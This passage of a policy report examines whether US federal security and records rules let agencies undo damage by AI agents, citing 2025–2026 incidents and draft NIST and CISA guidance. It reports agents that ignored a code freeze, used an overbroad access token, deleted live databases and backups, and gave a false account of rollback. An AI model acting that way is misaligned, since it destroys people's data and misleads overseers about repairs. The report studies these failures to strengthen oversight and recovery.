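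The freeze was only an instruction, so nothing prevented the agent from ignoring it. A permission setting that blocked the agent from changing the live database would have enforced the freeze. Least privilege (AC-6), which limits each account to the access it needs, and CM-5, which restricts who can change a system, support such a setting. Replit later introduced automatic separation between development and live databases. Staff also need a tested contingency plan because software that has just caused damage may give unreliable information about how to repair it, as the agent's false statement about the rollback shows.

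Replit's rollback has the same drawback as the benefits agency's midnight backup. A rollback discards all changes made after the chosen checkpoint, including the user's own, according to company documentation quoted by The Stack.

In February 2026 Alexey Grigorev, an engineer who runs online courses, lost a database holding two and a half years of students' work, including one table with 1,943,200 rows. He was using Claude Code, an agent from Anthropic, with Terraform, a tool that creates and removes cloud equipment according to a file listing what exists. The agent was supposed to delete duplicate equipment, but it had unpacked an old archive containing the list for his live course platform, and it ran Terraform's "destroy" command on everything in that list. Grigorev's account, alexeyondata's *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, says this also deleted his automatic backups. Amazon's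 support staff found a copy that he could not see and restored it 24 hours after the deletion.

A backup that the agent could not delete would have helped most. CP-9 requires agencies to protect their backups, but CP-9(7), which would require two people to approve a deletion, is optional. Since the incident, Grigorev has run destructive commands himself and kept some backups outside Terraform. He also restores a copy of the database every day to check that it works, which is far more testing than NIST's baselines require.

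In April 2026, a Cursor coding agent was working in a test environment at PocketOS, which provides software to car rental businesses, when it ran into a problem with its credentials. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume, which turned out to hold the live database. The deletion took about nine seconds. PocketOS appeared to have lost three months of reservations, and the disruption lasted 30 hours, according to Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*. The hosting company, Railway, restored the data within 30 minutes of its chief executive learning of the problem.

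Railway's Abdelwahab explains in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the agent had found an access token on the user's machine. The token gave it the widest access available, when it needed much less. AC-6 is meant to prevent this. The deletion command also took effect immediately, although the same action on Railway's website had a 48-hour waiting period. Railway has since added the waiting period to commands sent by software.

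That deletion took nine seconds, too little time for anyone to stop it partway through. When an agent can do damage that quickly, a person has to approve the action beforehand or be able to undo it afterwards. PocketOS's founder, Jeremy Crane, called for confirmation steps that an agent can't complete by itself, such as a text message to a person. The optional control on dual authorization could serve that purpose. NIST's baselines don't specifically require a waiting period before a deletion becomes final.

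Incidents have continued through 2026. *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes* (Cross, 2026) reports that in September, Claude Code deleted about 48,000 files in 103 seconds, despite an instruction to modify only a test copy. In November, Claude deleted a law professor's syllabus and a year of lecture notes while renumbering pages. He recovered them because Dropbox kept earlier versions where Claude couldn't reach them. Another victim seems to have fared worse. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* describes an agent that wiped a finished season from a production server, leaving the show unable to air.

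These cases came to light because they were dramatic or because someone chose to write about them, so they can't be used to estimate how often agents cause damage. They do suggest that the most valuable protection against deletion is a copy the agent can't reach. The benefits case is harder in one respect, because when an agent alters some records in a busy database, restoring a backup also erases the correct work done in the same hours. After a deletion, there is often little recent work left to erase.

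### The case for the existing controls

One could argue that the rules need no additions for AI agents. An agent can act only through an account, a token or some other credential, and the security controls govern those regardless of who or what uses them. Railway's system treated the request to delete PocketOS's database like any other request with a valid token. On this view an agent is simply a software account, and three groups of controls already bind it:

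- Least privilege: AC-6 requires an agency to give users, and processes acting for them, only the access they need for their assigned tasks. It applies at moderate and high impact. Its enhancements at those levels require agencies to review privileges periodically (AC-6(7)), log the use of privileged functions (AC-6(9)) and prevent ordinary users from running them (AC-6(10)).
- Change control: CM-3 and CM-5 require approval for configuration changes and restrict who can make them. They have no exception for AI.
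- Audit logging: AU-2 requires an agency to choose which events to log and explain why they are enough to support later investigations, as the text reproduced by FedRAMP shows. AU-3 lists what each log entry must contain. AU-12 requires the system to generate the entries, and STIGViewer lists it in the low, moderate and high baselines.

The incidents fit this argument. Grigorev called the loss of his database "my fault". Claude had advised him to keep his new project separate from the course platform, but he combined them to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month. *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026) reports that after a series of outages, Amazon also attributed one incident to human error, a mistake by an engineering team that its systems had allowed to have "broader impact than it should have". Internal documents originally listed AI-assisted changes as a factor in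 a trend of incidents, but someone removed the reference before a meeting about the outages.

Federal audits also support the argument. The Agriculture Department, for example, put most of its operational AI into use without an authorization to operate. An agency that skips the existing process would probably skip a new one too. Ordinary software can also cause the same harm as an agent. The mistyped income limit did its damage without any AI, so a rule only for AI agents wouldn't have helped.

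This view largely addresses the gap for agents that manage computers, because AC-6 and CM-5 apply to them even if M-25-21 doesn't class them as high-impact. An agent without permission to delete live storage can't delete it, even if it tries. But AC-6 isn't in the baseline for low-impact systems, so the gap remains there.

The existing controls can also go a long way towards selective reversal. If the agent has its own account and the agency chose to log case closures, staff could repair most of the damage like this:

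1. They search the log for every case that the agent's account closed between 9:00 and 15:00, which gives them a list of 3,600 cases.
2. They restore the midnight backup onto a spare machine and leave the live database alone.
3. They copy the old status of the listed cases from the spare machine into the live database.
4. They set aside any listed case that someone else has changed since midnight and check it by hand.

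This would keep the caseworkers' 2,000 entries and might take an evening. An agency that had prepared and practiced the procedure would have little need for new rules on this point.

But the controls don't require the agency to prepare it. AU-2 lets each agency choose which events to log, and an agency might leave out case closures as routine business. AU-3 requires each entry to show what happened, when and where it happened, its source, its outcome and who or what was involved. An entry such as "10:14, benefits agent, closed case 48213, successful" would meet that requirement without recording the previous status. Staff would then depend on the backup, which doesn't include anything that changed between midnight and the closure.

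The log may not identify the agent either, because some agents work through a person's login. NIST's control on user identification, IA-2, links a process to the user it acts for, so the log could correctly list a caseworker as the source of 3,600 case closures that the agent made for her. If she also closed 15 cases herself that day, staff would have to find those 15 before reversing the rest. Disabling the account to stop the agent would also lock her out.

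Least privilege (AC-6) has a more basic limit. It restricts the kinds of action an agent can take but doesn't test whether each action is right. An agent whose job is to close cases needs permission to close them, so it could still close the wrong ones. An agency could narrow that permission with AC-3(13), which lets access depend on factors such as the type of action and the time of day. For example, the agent might be able to close cases only while a supervisor is on duty. AC-4(9) requires human review of selected information flows, so a person could check each batch of letters before it goes to an outside mailing company. Both are optional enhancements, and neither is in a baseline.

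Change control has a similar limit, since it covers settings and software rather than ordinary case records. It also depends on people reading what they approve. One Amazon engineer told Nolan that colleagues relied so heavily on AI that "they stop reviewing the code altogether". David Loker, of the code review company CodeRabbit, described AI-written code that looked valid and might have passed a quick review, but would have taken down the company's live database.

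The disagreement is partly about whether the rules should give a careful agency the tools it needs or guarantee that every compliant agency can undo an AI agent's mistakes. The existing controls come close to meeting the first standard, and applying them better would have prevented or shortened most of the incidents above. They fall well short of the second, which seems more appropriate for systems that pay people's benefits, because the households whose cases the agent closed had no say in how carefully the agency filled in the details the rules leave to it.

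### Will the log still exist?

Selective reversal depends on a log that survives until someone discovers the error. In August 2026 the National Archives told agencies in its *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials* that using AI does not in itself create federal records, and that an audit trail does not become a record merely because it is kept in an AI system.

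An audit trail becomes a record if the agency captures it and uses it, for example in an investigation. But there is no investigation until someone notices the wrong closures. Before then, the agency could treat the agent's audit trail as a non-record and delete it without following an approved retention schedule, so it may be gone by the time staff need it. The risk is greater if the only copy is on the AI vendor's platform, because the National Archives doesn't necessarily treat information that a vendor passively keeps as received by the agency.

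The guidance doesn't permit agencies to delete everything. Whether something is a record depends partly on whether the agency relied on it to make decisions or built it into its own systems, and a log of benefit closures could meet both tests. The National Archives also expects agencies' retention policies to protect the legal and financial rights of people affected by government actions. An agency may still destroy a record it no longer needs if the record is "transitory", meaning the agency needs it for less than 180 days and doesn't need it to meet legal or financial obligations. A log that could settle a benefits appeal seems to fail the second condition.

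The security controls still apply. In *Memorandum to Federal Agency Records Officers*, the cover note to the guidance, Fischer confirms that the guidance covers only the Federal Records Act and sets no policy on security or AI governance. One of the security controls, AU-11, requires agencies to retain audit logs to support later investigations. But each agency chooses how long to keep them, and the period must be consistent with its records retention policy. An agency that decides its AI agents' logs are not records might keep them only briefly.

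The guidance describes five common uses of AI, all of them research, writing or meeting tasks, such as summarizing documents. None involves an agent that changes records by itself. The National Archives says it may issue more guidance as new uses emerge. Until then, an agency can avoid the problem by deciding in advance to keep each agent's log, including the values it replaced, for at least as long as people have to appeal.

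### The gaps and the nearest provisions

| Gap | Nearest existing provision | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| The duty to recover may not cover authorized mistakes | CP-10 and Circular A-130 | Wrong changes by authorized software as an explicit trigger |
| Agencies can leave out the main approval and override controls | AC-3(2), CP-12 and SI-17 | A place in a baseline, or a duty to explain why the agency left them out |
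| Agencies don't have to be able to undo changes selectively | CP-9, CP-10(2) and AU-3 | A duty to log old values, identify the agent and reverse its changes alone |
| The fail-safe duty has two qualifications | M-25-21, section 4(b)(v) | A firm duty for agents that act without prior approval |
| The AI rules cover the AI function but not the whole system | M-25-21, section 1(b) | A duty to check and pause other programs that use the agent's results |
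| Agents that manage computers may not count as high-impact | M-25-21, sections 5 and 6, with AC-6 and CM-5 as a partial substitute | A presumption that covers agents able to delete or alter important systems |
| Nothing limits the time between an error and its discovery | AU-6, AC-2(12) and M-25-21, section 4(b)(iii) | A maximum review interval, or an automatic alert for unusual numbers of changes |
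| Different officials can accept the AI risk and the security risk | Circular A-130 and M-25-21, section 3(b)(i) | A joint review of how staff would reverse the agent's actions |

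## Would the rules now being drafted for AI agents close the gaps?

The drafts and guidance from 2025 and 2026 would narrow several of the gaps but fully close none. All of these documents are voluntary, and none comes from OMB, which could make them binding. The most important text for AI agents is NIST's planned set of security controls for them, but NIST had not posted even a draft on the project's page by early December 2026.

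### The overlays for agents

NIST plans to adapt SP 800-53 to AI through overlays. In August 2025 it released a concept paper for the project, then called Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS). On 20 October 2026 it renamed the project Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems (COSIS) to follow the president's order on terminology. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* lists five proposed uses: generative AI assistants, predictive AI, single agents, several agents working together, and AI development.

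It makes sense that NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* treats groups of agents separately from single agents. The main difference it gives is that agents in a group coordinate their actions. At the benefits agency from the earlier example, one agent might look for duplicate cases, another might close them, and a third might write to the households. To undo a mistake by the first agent, staff would have to trace how the mistake affected what the other two did.

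The project is late. NIST originally planned to publish a draft overlay in early fiscal 2026, which began in October 2025. In January 2026 it published only an annotated outline for predictive AI and promised the first full drafts by the end of June. In early December the project page still linked to nothing newer than the outline. NIST plans to put the agent overlays in one volume and release it last. NIST (2026) expects to finish the series in 2027, "pending available resources".

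### What the predictive AI outline selects

The outline is the best available evidence of how NIST might write the agent overlays. It covers 11 controls in detail and proposes 48 more. The table shows how the outline treats the main configuration, recovery and override controls.

| Control | Treatment in the outline | In the moderate baseline? |
|---|---|---|
| CM-2 (baseline configuration) | Covered in detail | Yes |
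| CM-4 (impact analysis) | Covered in detail | Yes |
| CM-3, CM-5 and CM-6 (changes and settings) | Proposed | Yes |
| CM-4(1) (separate test environment) | Proposed | No |
| CM-2(3) (earlier configurations) | Not listed | Yes |
| CP-9 and CP-10 (backup and recovery) | Not listed | Yes |
| SI-17 (fail-safe procedures) | Proposed | No |
| SI-7(5) (automatic response to integrity violations) | Proposed | No |
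| AC-3(2) (approval by two people) | Not listed | No |
| AC-3(10) and SI-10(1) (manual overrides) | Not listed | No |
| CP-12 (safe mode) | Not listed | No |

The overlay's lack of contingency controls matters less because NIST assumes that agencies using it have already implemented the moderate baseline, which includes CP-9, CP-10 and CM-2(3). But the overlay also omits AC-3(2) and CP-12, which are not in any baseline. NIST describes the list as incomplete, so it could still add either one.

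The assumption also leaves out low-impact systems. If an agency applied the overlay to one without first adding the moderate controls, it might not have to keep any earlier configuration.

The text on CM-2 could help with rollback. NIST suggests including model configuration files, data pipelines and AI software in the baseline configuration. If an agency did so on a moderate-impact system, CM-2(3) would require it to keep earlier versions of those items. This would partly make up for the lack of such a requirement in M-25-21. It would help less with a vendor-hosted model, because the agency may have no copy of the model itself.

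The text on CM-4 would widen the analysis that staff do before a change. NIST warns that a minor change to a predictive AI system can greatly alter how the model behaves, and it adds model behavior and "overall risk" to the usual security and privacy questions. An analyst would therefore have a reason to ask whether an update makes the model reject more people, even if the update is secure.

SI-17 would be the most useful of the proposed additions if NIST carried it over to the agent overlay, but an agency could still choose a weak response to a failure.

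### Attacks and honest mistakes

NIST's method may be a poor fit for mistakes an agent makes without being attacked. NIST chooses controls for the overlays partly by matching each attack in a catalog of attacks on AI to safeguards in SP 800-53. Every control that the outline covers in detail ends with the code of at least one attack. Nobody had attacked the benefits agent when it closed 3,600 cases because families shared a street address, so NIST would have no obvious attack code to start from.

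NIST (2026) released a new draft of the attack catalog on 9 November, this time focused on agents, and is taking comments until 18 December. This should improve the overlays' coverage of threats such as prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that an agent reads. A more complete list of attacks still won't lead NIST to controls for mistakes that involve no attacker. However, the method isn't completely rigid, since the text on CM-4 mentions bias, drift and inaccurate output.

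The outline also adds few new duties. In its summary of the 11 detailed controls, NIST marks changes to the explanatory discussion of all 11 and fills in a blank for one (vulnerability scanning), but it doesn't change the wording of any. Six of the 11 are outside the moderate baseline, so selecting them would add requirements. For the other five, an agency that adopted the overlay would mostly get better advice on requirements it already has.

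An agent overlay could do much more, since NIST allows overlays to set values and change the wording of controls. It could cover the benefits agency's problem with additions like these:

- AU-3(1), which applies from moderate impact, requires logs to contain whatever extra information the agency specifies. The overlay could specify the previous value of every record an agent changes.
- SI-17 could list an unusual number of changes as a failure and pausing the agent as the response.
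- AC-3(2) could require two approvals for any batch of closures above a set size.
- CP-10 could name large-scale wrong changes by authorized software as a reason to start recovery, and CP-4 could require staff to practice reversing them.

The addition to AU-3(1) would probably achieve the most for the least effort. It only supplies a value for a blank that agencies must already fill in, so it needs no new control.

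### What NIST asked about undoing an agent's actions

Another part of NIST, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), has addressed reversal directly. On 8 January, it published the *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026). The request concerned agents that make lasting changes outside themselves, a description that fits an agent that closes cases. In question 4(b), CAISI asked how far people had got in practice with "undoes, rollbacks, or negations for unwanted actions or trajectories" (a trajectory is a sequence of actions). This was one of nine questions that CAISI asked people with limited time to prioritize.

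Other questions covered approvals for consequential actions, ways to monitor agents, and how patching an agent differs from patching ordinary software. CAISI also included the risk that a model nobody has tampered with could still damage data integrity, which is much closer to the benefits case than a catalog of attacks is.

Neither the request nor the comments it drew created any duties, but the comments show what companies and researchers consider possible. Scott Wallsten and Sarah Oh Lam of the Technology Policy Institute, a think tank, reviewed more than 80 substantive comments. *Securing AI Agent Systems* (Wallsten and Lam, 2026) lists monitoring with rollback among the most common concrete requests, along with an overlay for agents and human oversight that increases with the stakes. For example, the software company Elastic proposed a system that learns how an agent normally behaves,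 isolates it if it acts suspiciously, and rolls back its actions before the damage spreads.

A few of the comments address particular weaknesses in the federal rules:

- Anthropic and Microsoft argued that the definition of an incident in FISMA and in NIST's guide to incident response doesn't fit an authorized agent that causes harm. The same problem arises in deciding whether CP-10 applies to the 3,600 wrong closures.
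- Splunk, the Partnership on AI and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology said that standards for logging and observing agents are underdeveloped. Without good logs, staff can't separate the agent's changes from the caseworkers'.
- Several companies wanted at least one fixed safeguard outside the model, because attackers can get past the model's own defenses. A cap on the number of closures, enforced by the database, would be one. It would also work against a mistake.

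Princeton researchers argued that agents in critical infrastructure need to be 99.9% to 99.999% reliable. That would greatly reduce the number of errors, but someone would still have to fix the rest. If the benefits agent handled 3,600 cases with 99.9% reliability, it would get about four wrong:

3,600 cases × 0.1% = 3.6 wrong results

In May, CAISI staff published their own account of the answers, *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026). It reports wide agreement that ordinary cybersecurity principles still apply to agents but need adapting. Commenters wanted the government to provide implementation guidance, help people share information and promote standards. The abstract doesn't list rollback among the findings.

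CAISI also launched the AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026. According to ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026), it supports industry-led standards, open-source protocols, and research on agents' security and identity. The initiative could eventually produce a common way to record or reverse agents' actions, but it doesn't by itself require federal agencies to use one.

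### Knowing which agent acted

NIST's work on agent identity matters for selective reversal because staff have to know which changes an agent made. That is hard to tell if the agent works through a caseworker's login.

NIST published a concept paper on identity and authorization for agents in February 2026 and took comments until 2 April, according to Pillsbury (2026), a law firm. The OpenID Foundation (2026), which develops standards for logging in, told NIST that the security of agents can't be assessed without asking how "their actions can be attributed to responsible parties". Wallsten and Lam found that commenters on identity broadly agreed that NIST's existing digital identity guidelines are a good foundation but incomplete for agents. Many also wanted a way to revoke an agent's access at machine speed.

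The work was still at an early stage in the fall. *Back to the Future* (Fisher, 2026) opened a series of NIST blog posts in August, arguing that agents need a strong identity foundation. The series reached general design principles in late October with *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026). Concept papers and blog posts do not bind agencies.

The overlay project may close this gap first. In its text on least privilege, the predictive AI outline already suggests giving each AI service its own identity. It also proposes SA-8(22), a design principle under which an organization can trace actions to whoever they were taken for. But when an agent acts for a caseworker, tracing an action to her isn't enough if staff need to know that the agent took it.

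Even a perfect identity system would solve only part of the problem, because staff would still need a record of each case's previous status.

### The cybersecurity profile for AI

In December 2025 NIST released a preliminary draft of its Cyber AI Profile, IR 8596, which applies the NIST Cybersecurity Framework to AI. The framework lists security outcomes that organizations can pursue in different ways, and a profile explains how to prioritize them for a particular purpose. NIST took comments on the draft until 30 January 2026.

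The framework's recovery outcomes are sensible but general. An organization should select, scope and prioritize its recovery actions, check backups before restoring from them, and confirm that restored systems work normally. The word "scope" allows an organization to reverse only an agent's changes, but it equally allows one to restore the midnight backup and lose the caseworkers' 2,000 correct entries.

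A 2017 executive order requires federal agencies to use the framework, but the profile is nonbinding. *NIST Releases Draft Framework for AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment*, a law-firm analysis on Mondaq, suggests that the profile could still become a benchmark for judging whether an organization took enough care. The profile's main value for recovery would be to make agencies include AI in their existing plans, but it would not clarify the duty to recover from authorized mistakes.

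### Guidance from the cyber agencies

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian federal networks, published joint guidance on AI agents on 1 May 2026 with the National Security Agency (NSA) and partners in Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. Mayer Brown's *Multi Agency Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Systems* (2026) calls it the first cybersecurity guidance from these five countries specifically on agentic AI. The guidance is advisory, unlike the binding directives CISA can issue to civilian agencies.

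In July the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), one of the partners, recommended that humans approve agents' high-impact or sensitive actions. It also advised organizations to start with lower-risk uses before giving agents more freedom. A US agency that followed this advice would probably have the benefits agent only propose closures at first and let caseworkers carry them out. That would have exposed the shared-address error after a few cases.

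Australia's guidance for its own government, the Digital Transformation Agency's *Agentic AI addendum* (June 2026), is more direct about reversal. It calls for kill switches and rollback to halt an agent, contain the harm and "restore the last known safe state". No US text on agents described here goes as far for everyday use by agencies. But last night's backup could count as the safe state, as it can under CP-10.

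The most detailed US guidance on stopping agents came out in October. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) contains ten voluntary practices, mainly for organizations that train or test highly capable agents. The three agencies add that the practices may also apply to those that deploy such agents. For a benefits agency, the most relevant advice is to:

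- give the agent instructions that clearly define its task and limits
- decide in advance how to respond to particular scenarios, and automate the response
- build a way to block, contain or terminate the agent's activity quickly
- run drills that cover detection, response and recovery

The advice on drills is stricter than CP-4, which a moderate-impact system can satisfy with a tabletop exercise. A mechanism for stopping the agent would serve the same purpose as the fail-safe in M-25-21, but without that memo's exception for existing agency practices. But none of the ten practices is binding on agencies.

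The recovery stage has a single practice, which is to verify and strengthen containment before letting the agent resume. This is useful, mainly for making the agent safe to restart, but the 3,600 households need their cases reopened whether or not it ever runs again.

NIST, NSA and CISA also define a new kind of event, the "SI control incident". It occurs when an agent takes significant actions without instruction, and these compromise the policies or controls that limit its task or ensure human oversight. The agencies explain that this can happen without an ordinary cybersecurity incident, for example through an unauthorized financial transaction. The definition therefore partly addresses Anthropic's and Microsoft's objection.

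It would still miss some of the mistakes that matter most to the benefits agency. The wrong closures might count as uninstructed actions if the agent misread its task, but not if staff had told it to close cases with the same address. *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents* (Townsend, 2026) presents the practices as a response to rogue agents, which don't include agents that obey bad instructions.

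### What adoption would change

For each of the eight gaps in the previous section, the table shows what would probably happen if agencies adopted the drafts and guidance as they stand. Entries that rely on the predictive AI outline depend on the agent overlays being similar to it.

| Gap | Most relevant text | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| The duty to recover may not cover authorized mistakes | October 2026 practices | Narrowed for uninstructed actions only |
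| The main approval and override controls are optional | Overlays | Narrowed by SI-17; AC-3(2) and CP-12 still missing |
| Agencies don't have to be able to undo changes selectively | Identity work and overlays | Narrowed; no duty to log old values |
| The fail-safe duty has two qualifications | Overlays and October 2026 practices | Narrowed, but M-25-21 is unchanged |
| The AI rules don't cover the whole system | Overlays (CM-4) | Slightly narrowed; no duty to pause other programs |
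| Agents that manage computers may not be high-impact | Overlays | Mostly closed for security, not for human oversight |
| Nothing limits the time before someone finds an error | Overlays (SI-4(2)) | Narrowed by automatic alerts; no time limit |
| Different officials can accept the AI and security risks | None | Left open |

NIST's overlays could help most with agents that manage computers, since these agents can fall outside M-25-21's high-impact category. The overlays apply to a type of technology, so an agency that adopted the agent overlay would have to secure such an agent whether or not officials had classed it as high-impact.

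An overlay is unlikely to bring together the official who accepts the AI risk and the one who authorizes the database, because it adjusts security controls, while M-25-21 sets up the separate process for accepting AI risk. OMB would be the natural body to connect the two officials, perhaps by requiring a joint recovery test before any agent can change live records.

Publishing an overlay does not make it binding. NIST says organizations may use "as many – or as few" of the overlays' suggestions as they want. An agency could make an overlay binding by writing it into its security policy, as the Education Department has done with some optional controls, or it could put parts of the overlay in a contract. FedRAMP could apply it to cloud vendors, or OMB could require it across the government.

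Wallsten and Lam expect some of this to happen without a formal mandate, because voluntary NIST standards tend to end up in federal procurement, insurance and negligence cases. They also warn that if NIST builds its guidance around one company's approach to agent identity, every competitor will have to design for it. A trade group for app developers raised a related worry in its comments, that rules written with the largest cloud companies in mind could shut out small ones. Requiring a result, such as the ability to restore the previous value of any record an agent changes, would carry less of that risk than requiring a particular product design.

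Agencies can already add SI-17 or AC-3(2) to a system through tailoring, and require audit records to include old values under AU-3(1), without waiting for NIST. Any agency that deploys an agent before the overlays are finished in 2027 will have to make those choices itself.
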